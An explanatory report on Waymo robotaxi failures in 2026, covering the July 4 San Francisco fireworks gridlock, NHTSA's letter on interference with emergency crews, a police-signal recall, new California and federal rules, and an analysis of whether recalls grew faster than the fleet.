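Waymo may not return to freeways everywhere at once. In California, it needs the DMV's approval. It left freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida voluntarily and could return there sooner, but it would be using either the same software that California has yet to accept or a new remedy not yet proven on the road.

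## The Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront on July 4, 2026, to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of Waymo's riders still had no access to freeway trips, so its cars had to bring them in and out on ordinary streets, which soon filled up. Dozens of the cars got stuck, some for hours, on roads that buses and other drivers needed. The power cut in December had taken Waymo by surprise, but the company knew the date and place of the fireworks in advance and had made plans with the city.

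### How the evening went

The fireworks marked the country's 250th anniversary and were due to start at 9:30 p.m. Spectators crowded into the Marina district and the Presidio, a park and former army base beside the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed to traffic, so nobody could leave by driving north.

The city's emergency center began receiving reports of stalled Waymos before 7:30 p.m., according to the Times article in The Star. More than 30 of the cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, as a photograph in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) shows. Inside the Presidio, a long line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, which leads to one of the park's roundabouts (Barmann, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, 2026).

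At Lake and Arguello, on the southern edge of the Presidio, a single disabled Waymo caused a jam. Other Waymos waited behind it instead of driving around it, and the line of traffic behind them stretched far into the park. *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes a resident, Andy Nikolaeff, who watched human drivers "slowly figuring out that the Waymos weren't moving" and overtaking them one by one. A stationary car in heavy traffic is usually waiting for the car ahead, so the mistake was easy to make, but the robotaxis apparently did not notice it.

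Some drivers spent more than three hours stuck behind Waymos. Near the Marina, people were still at a standstill after 1:30 a.m., according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* (2026).

Nobody has published a total for the stalled cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) put the number in the dozens, and one witness counted about 20 in a single jam. Waymo mentioned only "several" in its first statement. It eventually gave the CPUC a count of stops for the power cut, but it has released no similar figure for July 4. It confirmed that some cars ran out of battery and needed towing, but did not say how many.

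Far fewer cars probably stalled on July 4 than in December. But almost all the cars that stopped in December resumed driving on their own, while some on July 4 could not move at all.

### Two cars and two fireworks

The Star reports that Rose Peterson and her fiancé were taking a Waymo back to a hotel, a trip that should have taken five minutes. While the car waited at an intersection, a man placed a firework on the road and lit it. The car then drove over the firework as it exploded. In her video of the ride, Peterson asks, "Are we on fire, dude?"

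A second video, described by Gazetteer SF, shows the car tipping over the firework, which then shot projectiles at cars, homes and people on the sidewalk. Inside the car, Peterson smelled burning. The Waymo kept going until it stalled at another intersection, where the couple got out and walked. The whole journey took about an hour. Waymo said the car was undamaged and that the company had contacted Peterson afterwards.

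The other car, which was empty, drove into a firework on Connecticut Street in Potrero, across the city from the Presidio, and caught fire. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

Waymo has not explained why the cars drove on. Peterson's car may not have detected the firework, or the software may have classified it as a small object that was safe to drive over. To recognize the danger, the software would have had to identify what the man was doing when he bent down in the road, which most human drivers would understand immediately. Traffic did not cause either incident, so better crowd planning would probably not have prevented them.

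### Why the preparations were not enough

Waymo sent an employee to the city's emergency center for the evening and agreed to limit where riders could hail its cars. It also had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars, according to San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen.

In a letter cited by the Times, the city's emergency management department said that some of the cars that stalled before the show ran out of power and that tow trucks could not reach them because of the traffic. Clearing them took two hours. If the two hours began with the first reports, the cars were in the way until about the start of the show, while most of the crowd was arriving.

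A team of drivers could not solve the problem because cars with flat batteries needed tow trucks. A person can drive a car away only if the trouble is with its software and it still has power. The cars with flat batteries also added to the traffic that kept the tow trucks out.

The Waymos whose batteries ran out were probably already low on charge when they got stuck. A stationary Waymo has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If they draw 3 kilowatts, which is a guess, three hours of waiting would use 9 kilowatt-hours, or about a tenth of the Jaguar's 90 kilowatt-hour battery. If the cars were low on charge, Waymo could have avoided much of the towing by sending only well-charged cars to the area.

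The limits on hailing restricted where riders could order a car, but did not necessarily stop cars from dropping people off nearby or driving through. Stephen Sherrill, the city supervisor for the Marina, later said that planning for "geofencing" (setting a digital boundary that the cars may not cross) "didn't happen for July Fourth". Since Waymo had agreed to some limits, Sherrill presumably meant that the city had not arranged a full exclusion zone.

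Waymo has not explained what stopped the first cars. In his letter to the state, Lurie wrote that they were struggling with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians even before the show. They probably stopped because a robotaxi waits for people to get out of its path, and in a dense crowd someone is always in the way. A human driver creeps forward until people make room. Remote agents can suggest another route, but that helps little if people are standing in every direction.

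Many people in the area also lost cell service. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without a connection cannot get help and that Waymo has too few remote staff to free 100 cars at once. Waymo said in February that it had about 70 agents on duty for the whole fleet, which supports his point about staffing. It is unknown how many cars lost their connection that evening.

The manual controls may have failed as well. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Lurie as saying that, according to reports, "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". Lurie did not describe the fault or give the number of cars affected. He seems to mean the controls that police and firefighters use, which may differ from those used by the team Crispen mentioned.

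Waymo could also have stopped offering rides in the north of the city once the first cars stalled. That was about two hours before the show and at least another half hour before the crowd started to leave. None of the published accounts mentions a suspension.

### How much of the gridlock Waymo caused

Getting around San Francisco would have been difficult that evening even without robotaxis. Public transit carried 41,000 more riders than usual, and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and streets, admitted that it could not cope. One visitor described a shuttle bus line three people wide and 0.7 miles long, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock* (2026). About 45 minutes before the show, the agency told people to find another way to the Marina, such as walking, because its shuttles were stuck in traffic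 (Barmann, *SFMTA Apologizes as Supervisors Call For Hearing*, 2026).

That failure on the way in probably had little to do with Waymo. The shuttles were stuck around the Marina and Cow Hollow, while most of the stalled Waymos that witnesses could locate were in or near the Presidio. The city had also misjudged the crowds at its recent big events, and Sherrill said its estimates had been off by nearly 50 percent.

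Waymo's share of the blame is much clearer in the Presidio. Danielle Lam, who leads Uber's local policy work in California, made the case against Waymo in an email to the supervisors that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. She argued that where there are few ways in and out, "a few road obstructions can impact the entire transportation network". At 9 p.m., 66 percent of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, which the company counts as gridlock.

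Uber competes with Waymo, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Its figure shows how slow the traffic was but not why. Lam also called the evening twice as bad as the Saturday of Fleet Week in October 2025, which is a poor baseline. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco officials review Fleet Week plans to avoid crowd, traffic problems* (2026) reports that a federal government shutdown had led to the cancellation of that year's event. Lam's general argument is still sound, because a stalled car blocks one lane of a wide street but can hold up everyone behind it on a park road with one lane each way.

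Mayor Lurie came to put more of the blame on Waymo. The day after the fireworks, his statement said that "some people experienced delays" and did not name the company. Less than two weeks later, his letter to the state described immobilized robotaxis "bringing traffic to a standstill" and city shuttles trapped in the gridlock. The SFMTA had blamed the shuttles' problems on the size of the crowd. Lurie may have learned more in the meantime, but the city had just apologized for its own planning and so also had a reason to emphasize Waymo's part.

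Waymo at first blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Its spokesperson, Karp, later told the Times that several factors had caused the trouble and that Waymos "contributed to congestion" in the Presidio. This later account is fair but incomplete. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, likewise called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things", but he also wanted the state to consider keeping robotaxis off the streets during major events.

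On this evidence, the crowd, the bridge closure and the city's planning caused most of the delays, and Waymo made them considerably worse in and around the Presidio. Waymo has not published when and where its cars stalled, which we would need to know to divide responsibility more exactly.

### The city's inquiry

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had questioned Waymo in March about the power cut, walked for an hour home from the fireworks. Three days later, he formally asked the mayor's office and the transportation, emergency management and fire departments how they had coordinated and what they would improve, according to The Voice SF. The emergency management department's letter is probably its reply.

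The SFMTA promised to publish the results of its own inquiry within a month. Sherrill called for a hearing, which took place on September 3 and focused on plans for Fleet Week, the city's next big waterfront event. Supervisors questioned the emergency management, transportation, fire and police departments. ABC7's report of the hearing mentions no findings from the SFMTA's inquiry and no testimony from Waymo, which had answered questions in public after the power cut.

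### Lurie's request to the state

In mid-July, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, because a mayor has little authority over robotaxis in his own city. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

EVwire reports that Lurie's main proposal, "prove it before you deploy it", would require companies to show through testing and exercises that they were ready for major events before launching or expanding a driverless service. Lurie also asked for working overrides and for more information from the companies before, during and after large events, but he did not ask for a ban.

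Staging an exercise with 100,000 people would be hard, but many of the July 4 failures could be tested without a crowd. A company could show how it recovers a disabled car from a blocked street, whether a firefighter can take over a stalled one, and what its cars do when they lose their connection. The published excerpts of the letter do not include a standard for passing.

Waymo replied that it had "successfully supported" some of the city's biggest events, including the Super Bowl, World Cup games and the NBA's All-Star Weekend. These comparisons are imperfect because the Super Bowl and World Cup games were played in Santa Clara, about 40 miles away, although some of the related festivities were in the city.

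Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from big events could work for a while in some situations but was not a permanent solution. Janitors and emergency room staff still have to get to work and home on those nights. Smith also called what happened at the fireworks an early warning, since next time the cars could trap people or delay firefighters.

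California does not appear to have adopted Lurie's standard. About a month after the letter, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion in the state.

### Fleet Week

The next test of the city's planning was Fleet Week, from October 9 to 11, which organizers expected to draw more than a million visitors. This time the city set up a proper exclusion zone. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* (2026) reports that the city kept Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from operating in the whole Presidio and much of the Marina and the Embarcadero. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) describes the boundary as a ban on pickups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf. The city also added transit service and discouraged people from driving.

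San Francisco had used such a zone for other events, including the Outside Lands music festival, though never for Fleet Week, so the method was available before July 4. However, the city could not impose the zone without Waymo's consent.

There seem to have been no reports of another robotaxi jam that weekend, which is mildly encouraging. But Fleet Week is easier to manage than the fireworks. The air show takes place on three afternoons, and people can watch it from a wide area, so fewer of them try to leave the same place at the same time. The zone also kept robotaxis away from the densest crowds, so the weekend provided little evidence about whether they had become better at driving through them.

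## Emergency scenes and police directions

On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the administrator of the federal regulator NHTSA, publicly rebuked developers of driverless cars in a letter about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

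Morrison named no company and gave no dates, places or number of cases. But Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that Waymo was unmistakably the target, because the letter followed several prominent incidents involving its cars. Waymo declined to comment.

### What Morrison asked for

Morrison called on developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and wrote that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their proposals. Axios and The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* both reported a firmer requirement, that the companies had until the end of July to present solutions. A week after the letter, according to TTNews, the agency was still planning to hold the meetings "in the coming weeks". NHTSA does not appear to have published anything about their outcome.

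The letter was a request and set no penalty. Morrison warned that NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers against developers that ignored serious safety concerns. As of mid-July, however, the agency had not opened an investigation into the interference, though it often does for similar problems. Morrison also noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. NHTSA regulates vehicles rather than driving, so it has no direct equivalent of those penalties for a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance.

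Morrison's letter called the failures a "functional insufficiency", a term that safety engineers use when a system falls short although nothing in it has broken. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A month later, Waymo's spokesperson told the Times that the company's rate of edge cases was falling. If Morrison is right, that answer doesn't address the problem, because companies should have prepared their cars for emergency scenes before putting them on the road.

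The size of Waymo's fleet supports Morrison's view. A person might come across a street full of fire engines only a couple of times a year, but at twice a year per car, a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis would meet about 22 such scenes a day. But without a count of the failures, nobody outside NHTSA and the companies can tell how often the cars handle these scenes badly.

### Delays on record

The power cut of December 2025 is the best documented case. Stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, hindered firefighters and led dispatchers to call the company 31 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. Waymo's own account to the CPUC had mentioned only two cars that emergency workers moved. The 31 calls suggest that the city needed Waymo's help far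 more often than that account indicated.

In August 2025, near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, a driverless car became stranded near an active grass fire and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from a state senator's office. The release does not identify the company, so the car may not have been a Waymo.

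Neither document links a delay to a death or a worse injury. Such a link would be hard to prove for any single call, since nobody knows how the patient would have done if the ambulance had arrived sooner.

San Francisco complained about the problem long before Waymo's recent growth. In January 2023, its transportation authority told the CPUC about a series of 911 calls over driverless cars blocking traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. The city's firefighters have since been "practically writing the book" on how to deal with the cars in an emergency, according to Local News Matters (2026).

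### Why human directions are hard for software

At an ordinary intersection, Waymo's software has a map showing where the traffic lights are, and each light can show only a few signals. A police officer directing traffic is not on the map, may stand anywhere, and gives orders with arm movements that vary from one officer to another.

The software first has to determine whether a person in the road is directing traffic. Someone waving could be an officer, a construction worker, a driver who has just had a crash, or a pedestrian hailing a taxi. The software then has to determine whom the signal is for, because an officer may hold up one palm to stop the cars on one side while waving through the cars on the other.

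An officer's directions also override the traffic light. A car may have to stop at a green light or cross on a red one, and crossing on red would normally be among the worst mistakes it could make. If the software wrongly detects a direction to stop, the car usually just causes a delay, but if it wrongly detects a direction to cross on red, the car may drive into cross traffic.

A cautious designer would make the car obey a signal to stop more readily than a signal to go. But at an emergency scene, the officer may be trying to clear a path for a fire engine, and a car that hesitates would delay it. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, but waiting for an answer also holds up the fire engine.

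At emergency scenes, drivers have to interpret objects as well as gestures. A line of flares or a hose across the road means they must keep out, and they may need to reverse or turn around even where road markings forbid it. The traffic break on Interstate 280 in November posed a similar problem at higher speed, because drivers had to infer the order from the way a patrol car was moving.

### When the officer disappears from view

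One of Waymo's two recalls of November 19, 2026, followed a collision involving a car that had at first obeyed an officer directing traffic at an intersection. The collision happened after something temporarily blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal. The report gives no date or place for the collision and no information about injuries.

Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Put together, the two accounts suggest the following sequence, although Waymo has not confirmed it in these terms:

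1. The officer signaled to the car to stop, and it stopped.
2. Another vehicle or some other object came between the car and the officer.
3. The software no longer had a visible signal to obey and went back to the normal rules of the intersection.
4. The car moved off while the officer's order still applied, and the collision followed.

A human driver would normally remember the officer. Software can also keep track of things that are out of view, and often does so for a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. With an officer, the software also has to store the order and determine how long it lasts.

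Suppose that after losing sight of a police officer who has ordered it to stop, a Waymo car keeps following the order for four seconds, a number invented for this example. A 40-foot bus passing between them at 10 mph blocks the view for a little under three seconds, so the car is still waiting when the officer reappears. At 5 mph, the bus blocks the view for more than five seconds. The car stops following the order before then and, if the light is green, drives into traffic that the officer has just waved through.

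A car that remembers the officer's order for longer could be left waiting for a new signal after the officer has finished and walked away behind the bus. A better rule might be to follow the order until the car sees the officer again, receives a new signal, or sees that the surrounding traffic is following the lights. Remote staff can give only limited help because they look through the same cameras, and the bus blocks their view too.

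Waymo finished installing a software update on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. The update is meant to make the cars respond better to manual commands from police or other emergency personnel at intersections. Waymo has not publicly said whether the update lengthened the software's memory or changed something else. By early December, the update had been on the whole fleet for only a month, which is too short to judge it.

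The recall also covers only part of Morrison's complaint. It concerns people directing traffic at intersections, while the letter was mostly about cars entering emergency scenes and blocking crews. Even a complete fix for the recalled defect might not stop Waymo's cars from driving past a line of flares.

### Which rules are law

Several governments have tried to deal with the problem, but only California has binding rules on it among the measures below.

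| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's letter | A request, sent July 8, 2026 | Fix interference with first responders |
| California DMV regulations | Law; emergency duties began July 1, 2026 | Answer calls within 30 seconds and send cars away from emergencies |
| California's SB 1246 | Law; applies from July 1, 2028 | Send technicians to stuck cars |
| Federal AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Proposed | National hotline rule and standards for moving cars |
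| NHTSA performance standards | In development | Not yet published |

### California's rules since July

The state announced its new regulations on April 28, 2026, in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They put into practice a 2024 law that the legislature had passed after public safety officials in San Francisco raised concerns. Under the text of the rules, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company has had to certify since July 1 that:

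- Its staff pick up calls to a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds.
- Emergency workers next to a car can reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a voice device.
- Remote staff can immobilize the car, let an emergency worker move it, or make it move as the worker directs.
- The company orders its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an "emergency geofencing message" from an emergency official.

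The 30-second limit addresses one of the clearest failures in December, when a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, but it covers only the time until somebody answers. A prompt answer would not have freed the cars with flat batteries at the fireworks, because tow trucks could not reach them.

The rule on moving cars also lets Waymo choose how to comply. Its remote agents cannot steer, but the company can let a police officer or firefighter drive the car away. The work must then be done by people already dealing with the emergency. TTNews quotes Morrison as objecting to this kind of arrangement because crews do not bring extra people to an emergency scene.

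The company has two minutes to send the order, but the cars may take much longer to leave. On an open street at 25 mph, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes. In a jam like the one in the Presidio, it might not move at all, and a car that has lost its cellular connection will not receive the order.

Even so, the messages give local dispatchers, police and firefighters direct power over the fleet, which cities had lacked. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter a closed area. This power came too late for the fireworks because a company has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages. If San Francisco had asked on July 1, the day the requirement took effect, Waymo would have had until mid-August to provide it.

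A city probably also could not use such a message to plan for fireworks. State law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that requires immediate action. A jam that traps an ambulance may qualify once it has formed, but a show announced months in advance does not. This helps explain why San Francisco still needed Waymo's agreement for its exclusion zone at Fleet Week in October.

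### Tickets without fines

Police in California can now also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Covington (2026), a law firm, gives the start date as July 1, 2026. The Assembly's paper gives January 1, but July is more likely because the DMV adopted the regulations only in April.

The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration documents. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as a clear danger to others. The DMV can ask for the car's video and data on its speed, steering and braking.

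The Assembly's paper identifies two weak points in this procedure. First, police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department may depend on the company to report its own violation. Second, the notice carries no set penalty. Human drivers pay fines and can lose their licenses after enough tickets, but it is unclear what the DMV will do with a notice.

Koopman is less troubled by the lack of a fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he argued that a ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to a big company and that keeping count of violations might be enough to motivate it. Waymo paid every school bus ticket in Austin on time while the violations continued, which supports his point about fines. Whether keeping count works depends on the DMV receiving all the notices and acting on them.

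The DMV now has better ways to act. Under its old regulations, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. When cars from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now order such a cut itself, or restrict where, when and in what weather the cars drive, as it did when it banned Waymo's freeway driving in November.

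The regulations also require new reports on "immobilizations", including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. In the December power cut, almost all the cars eventually drove on by themselves, so most of that evening's stops would not be reported under the new rules, even if they had blocked an emergency vehicle.

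### A stricter law from 2028

California's governor signed another law, SB 1246, on September 30, 2026. It addresses several of the problems that the DMV's regulations leave open, but it does not apply until July 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026).

The main addition is the "local incident technician", a person who goes to a stuck car for the company and has the authority to move or tow it. The company must send one immediately when a car crashes or gets stuck, or when an emergency official asks. This makes the company, rather than police and firefighters, responsible for moving the car. The DMV has until July 2028 to set guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive.

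Companies must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support. That would rule out a queue like the one in December. But the law makes an exception for cellular network failures outside the company's control, which are likely in an earthquake. If a shared fault disables many cars at once, the company must tell the city where they are.

For the first time, cities and counties will be able to sue. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to meet the dispatch and notification duties, and up to $10,000 for each commercial robotaxi that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, so time the official spends on hold before making the request may not count.

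These penalties are small for a company of Waymo's size. If the $10,000 penalty had applied to each of the roughly 63 cars that people had to retrieve after the power cut, the total would have been about $630,000, less than 0.2 percent of one quarter's revenue at the Alphabet division that includes Waymo. The DMV must also publish quarterly figures on each company's response times, which may put more pressure on Waymo than the penalties do.

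### Objections to the bill

An earlier draft of SB 1246 was much tougher. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the draft required one remote worker for every three cars, regardless of how often the cars needed help. It also criticized a requirement that technicians reach any incident within 10 minutes, whatever the distance or traffic.

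Both objections had merit. Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. With all of them in service, the ratio would have required about 700 remote workers, ten times the number Waymo had on duty worldwide in February. A fixed ratio would also have required just as many workers even if the software needed help less often. The 10-minute limit would have been impossible to meet at the fireworks, where even tow trucks could not get through. The legislature removed both requirements before it passed the bill.

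The foundation also called the draft's California license requirement for remote staff arbitrary. The final law keeps a license requirement but applies it only to remote drivers, meaning people who brake, steer or accelerate from a distance. These drivers must also be in the United States. Waymo's agents in the Philippines give advice and do not drive, so these rules appear not to affect them. Legislators wrote in the law's introduction that people who provide "remote input" should be in the country too, but did not require it.

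The service workers' union SEIU California sponsored the bill, and associations of police chiefs, highway patrol officers and firefighters supported it. The unions also had an interest in protecting jobs, and the displacement of transportation workers is among the concerns listed in the law.

### Proposals in Washington

Representative Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area Democrat, introduced a bill in July that would apply some of California's rules nationwide. The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, starting 90 days after the bill became law. Companies would also have to give local emergency agencies and the Department of Transportation guides on how to move, disable and tow their cars, and the department would publish the guides online.

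Mullin's version of the two-minute rule is stricter than California's. Once officials ordered cars to avoid an area, the cars would have two minutes to comply, unless they were on the road only to leave that area. Officials could issue an order for any "safety hazard" and keep it in force for up to 72 hours at first. A city that expected dangerous crowding at a planned event would have a better case for issuing one.

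National standards for moving and towing the cars would take longer. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write them, and companies would have another year to comply. Cars already on the road could get a further year, so firefighters might wait four years before every company's cars met the same minimum standard.

The bill, H.R. 10033, had not advanced past introduction, according to PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Mullin will have to reintroduce it.

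NHTSA is working on performance standards for driverless cars, which would be the first in the world to meet the requirements of American vehicle safety law, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The standards would bind every company. The agency has also begun to draft its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, which would be voluntary.

American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that any laboratory running the same test gets the same result. This is straightforward for braking distance but harder for a police officer's wave, because a standard would have to specify who is waving, how, from where, and what blocks the car's view, such as a passing bus. A company could also train its software to pass the exact test without making it much better at understanding real officers. NHTSA could reduce that risk by varying the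 gestures and obstructions, but more variation would make it harder to keep the test objective.

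## Whether failures grew faster than the service

By early December 2026, Waymo had filed eight recalls, five of them in the previous 12 months. In raw numbers, Martin's August article in The Star was right that the glitches were growing along with the service. It is harder to tell whether failures also rose per car, per mile or per trip, and the answer depends on the measure.

### Eight recalls since February 2024

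| Reported | Defect | Vehicles | Events behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 16, 2024 | Misjudging the path of a vehicle towed at an angle | 444 | 2 collisions |
| June 10, 2024 | Hitting utility poles and similar objects | 672 | 1 collision |
| May 12, 2025 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions |
| December 10, 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, 1 other event |
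| May 6, 2026 | Entering flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 car lost |
| June 12, 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries |
| November 19, 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | 4,488 | 1 collision |

Most press counts agree with this list. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* called the school bus recall the fourth in two years, and Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* called the June 2026 recall the sixth. By that count, the November filings are the seventh and eighth.

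The sources disagree mostly about the November recalls. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* treats the two filings as a single recall, but Waymo filed them separately. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the number of vehicles at 3,871, which is the June figure. Rivers gives 4,488 for both November recalls. The school bus recall is easy to count twice because Waymo announced it about a week before the regulator published it, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) shows.

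### The recall arithmetic

Martin counted three recalls in the roughly eight months from December 2025 to August 2026, and three in the 22 months before that. The rate rose from 0.14 to 0.38 recalls a month, a factor of 2.75. According to the Times, the fleet grew from about 700 cars to nearly 4,000, more than fivefold. At first sight, the recall rate grew only about half as fast as the fleet.

That comparison makes Waymo look better than it should, because the recall figures are averages over two periods, while the fleet figures are for two moments, one of them more than halfway through the first period. A fairer comparison uses the average number of cars in each period. If the fleet grew steadily between the vehicle counts given in the recalls, it averaged roughly 1,700 cars in the first period and 3,700 in the second, or 2.2 times as many.

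Sources disagree, however, on the starting fleet size. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade outlet, put the fleet at over 1,500 cars in May 2025. If the fleet grew from 700 cars at the start of that year to 1,500 by May, the average for the first period drops to about 1,250, and the average fleet grew roughly threefold between the periods. Recalls per car rose by about a quarter or fell slightly, depending on which early figures are right.

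Including the November filings, Waymo had five recalls in the later 12-month period, about three times the pace of the first period. Its average fleet was between 2.4 and 3.1 times as large as in the first period, so by this count recalls grew at least as fast as the fleet.

Per mile driven, however, Waymo's recall rate fell by roughly a quarter. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Brady (2025), and 300 million in October 2026. Waymo filed three recalls in the first 100 million miles and five in the next 230 million or so, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

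All these results rest on very few recalls. Every event that Waymo listed for the school bus recall happened before December 2025, so the recall could equally be counted in the earlier period. That would give four recalls in 22 months and then two in eight months, only 1.4 times the earlier rate. Counting the two November filings as one, as Hogan did, would also lower the later rate by a fifth.

### Why a recall is a poor unit

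A single recall can cover one collision or many. The utility pole recall followed one collision in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, when an empty car hit a wooden pole at low speed while pulling over. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo updated the software and the map on all 672 cars, according to NHTSA. The recall over chains and gates covered 16 collisions across two years.

Recall dates also depend on decisions by Waymo and its regulator. By December 26, 2024, every Waymo car had the software that reduced collisions with chains and gates, but the company's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until May 2025, after long discussions with NHTSA about how to compare the risks. Waymo had also discussed the towed truck with NHTSA on five dates before its first recall. Recalls would increase without more failures if Waymo became quicker to file, which would fit its description of the recent recalls as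 proactive, or if NHTSA pressed harder.

A larger fleet also finds rare defects sooner. Suppose a defect occurs once every 50 million miles. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week will take about 25 weeks on average to encounter it, and one driving 6 million will take about eight. If the software contains many such defects, recalls will rise with mileage even if the software has not become worse. Hogan is fairly hopeful about this process and expects Waymo to solve unusual situations as its cars meet them, "recall by recall".

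The count also leaves out two of the worst evenings, the San Francisco power cut and the Fourth of July fireworks, because neither led to a recall. Together they immobilized more cars than all the events in the table.

### Who needs a count and who needs a rate

A passenger mainly needs to know the failure rate per trip. If one trip in 10,000 goes badly wrong, someone who takes two trips a week will experience this about once a century, however many other people use the service.

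Cities have to deal with the total number of incidents. At 500,000 trips a week, a rate of one incident per 10,000 trips produces 50 incidents a week across Waymo's markets. Doubling the trips and halving the rate would halve each passenger's risk per trip, but the cities would still have 50 incidents a week. For a fire department, the number of incidents on the same street at the same time matters even more.

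A regulator needs rates to help decide which problem is most urgent and totals to gauge how many people are exposed. It also needs to know whether a failure returns after a fix. But a single event can reveal a defect, as with the utility pole. When California's DMV banned Waymo from freeways, it cited repeated entries into construction zones and gave no rate.

### Rates that can be calculated

Public data include both a count and some measure of driving for a few types of failure. The school bus and freeway rows below use national mileage based on weekly estimates, including an assumed 5 million miles a week for the fall of 2026.

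| Failure | Count | Miles driven | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus citations tied to the defect, September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 | About 15 million | 0.8 |
| Entries into closed freeway lanes or zones, April 11 to May 18, 2026 | 13 | About 21 million | 0.6 |
| Entries into closed freeway lanes, October 1 to November 9, 2026 | 11 | About 29 million | 0.4 |
| Remote assistance stops in California, third quarter of 2026 | 161,824 | 33.3 million | 4,900 |
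| Stops of two minutes or more in the San Francisco power cut | 1,593 | Perhaps 35,000 to 55,000 | 30,000 to 45,000 |

Waymo's rate of school bus citations per mile seems to have fallen a great deal. Its cars were driving much farther in 2026, so at the 2025 rate it would have received about 30 citations in the same seven weeks of that year. The company said in November that it had received none since March, and Austin's cameras were recording in both years.

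The freeway rate fell by about a third, but this is weaker evidence without figures for freeway miles or the number of closures the cars met. The 13 spring entries also happened on only three days. Repeats of the same mistake by several cars on one day provide much less information than the same number of unrelated mistakes, so a single bad night could reverse the apparent improvement.

The figure for the power cut is an estimate, because Waymo did not disclose how far the 829 cars in the area drove that day. If each car covered the fleet's average distance for the 11 hours, the cars stopped about once every 20 to 35 miles. Many were parked or standing still for much of the evening, so they probably stopped more often per mile than this.

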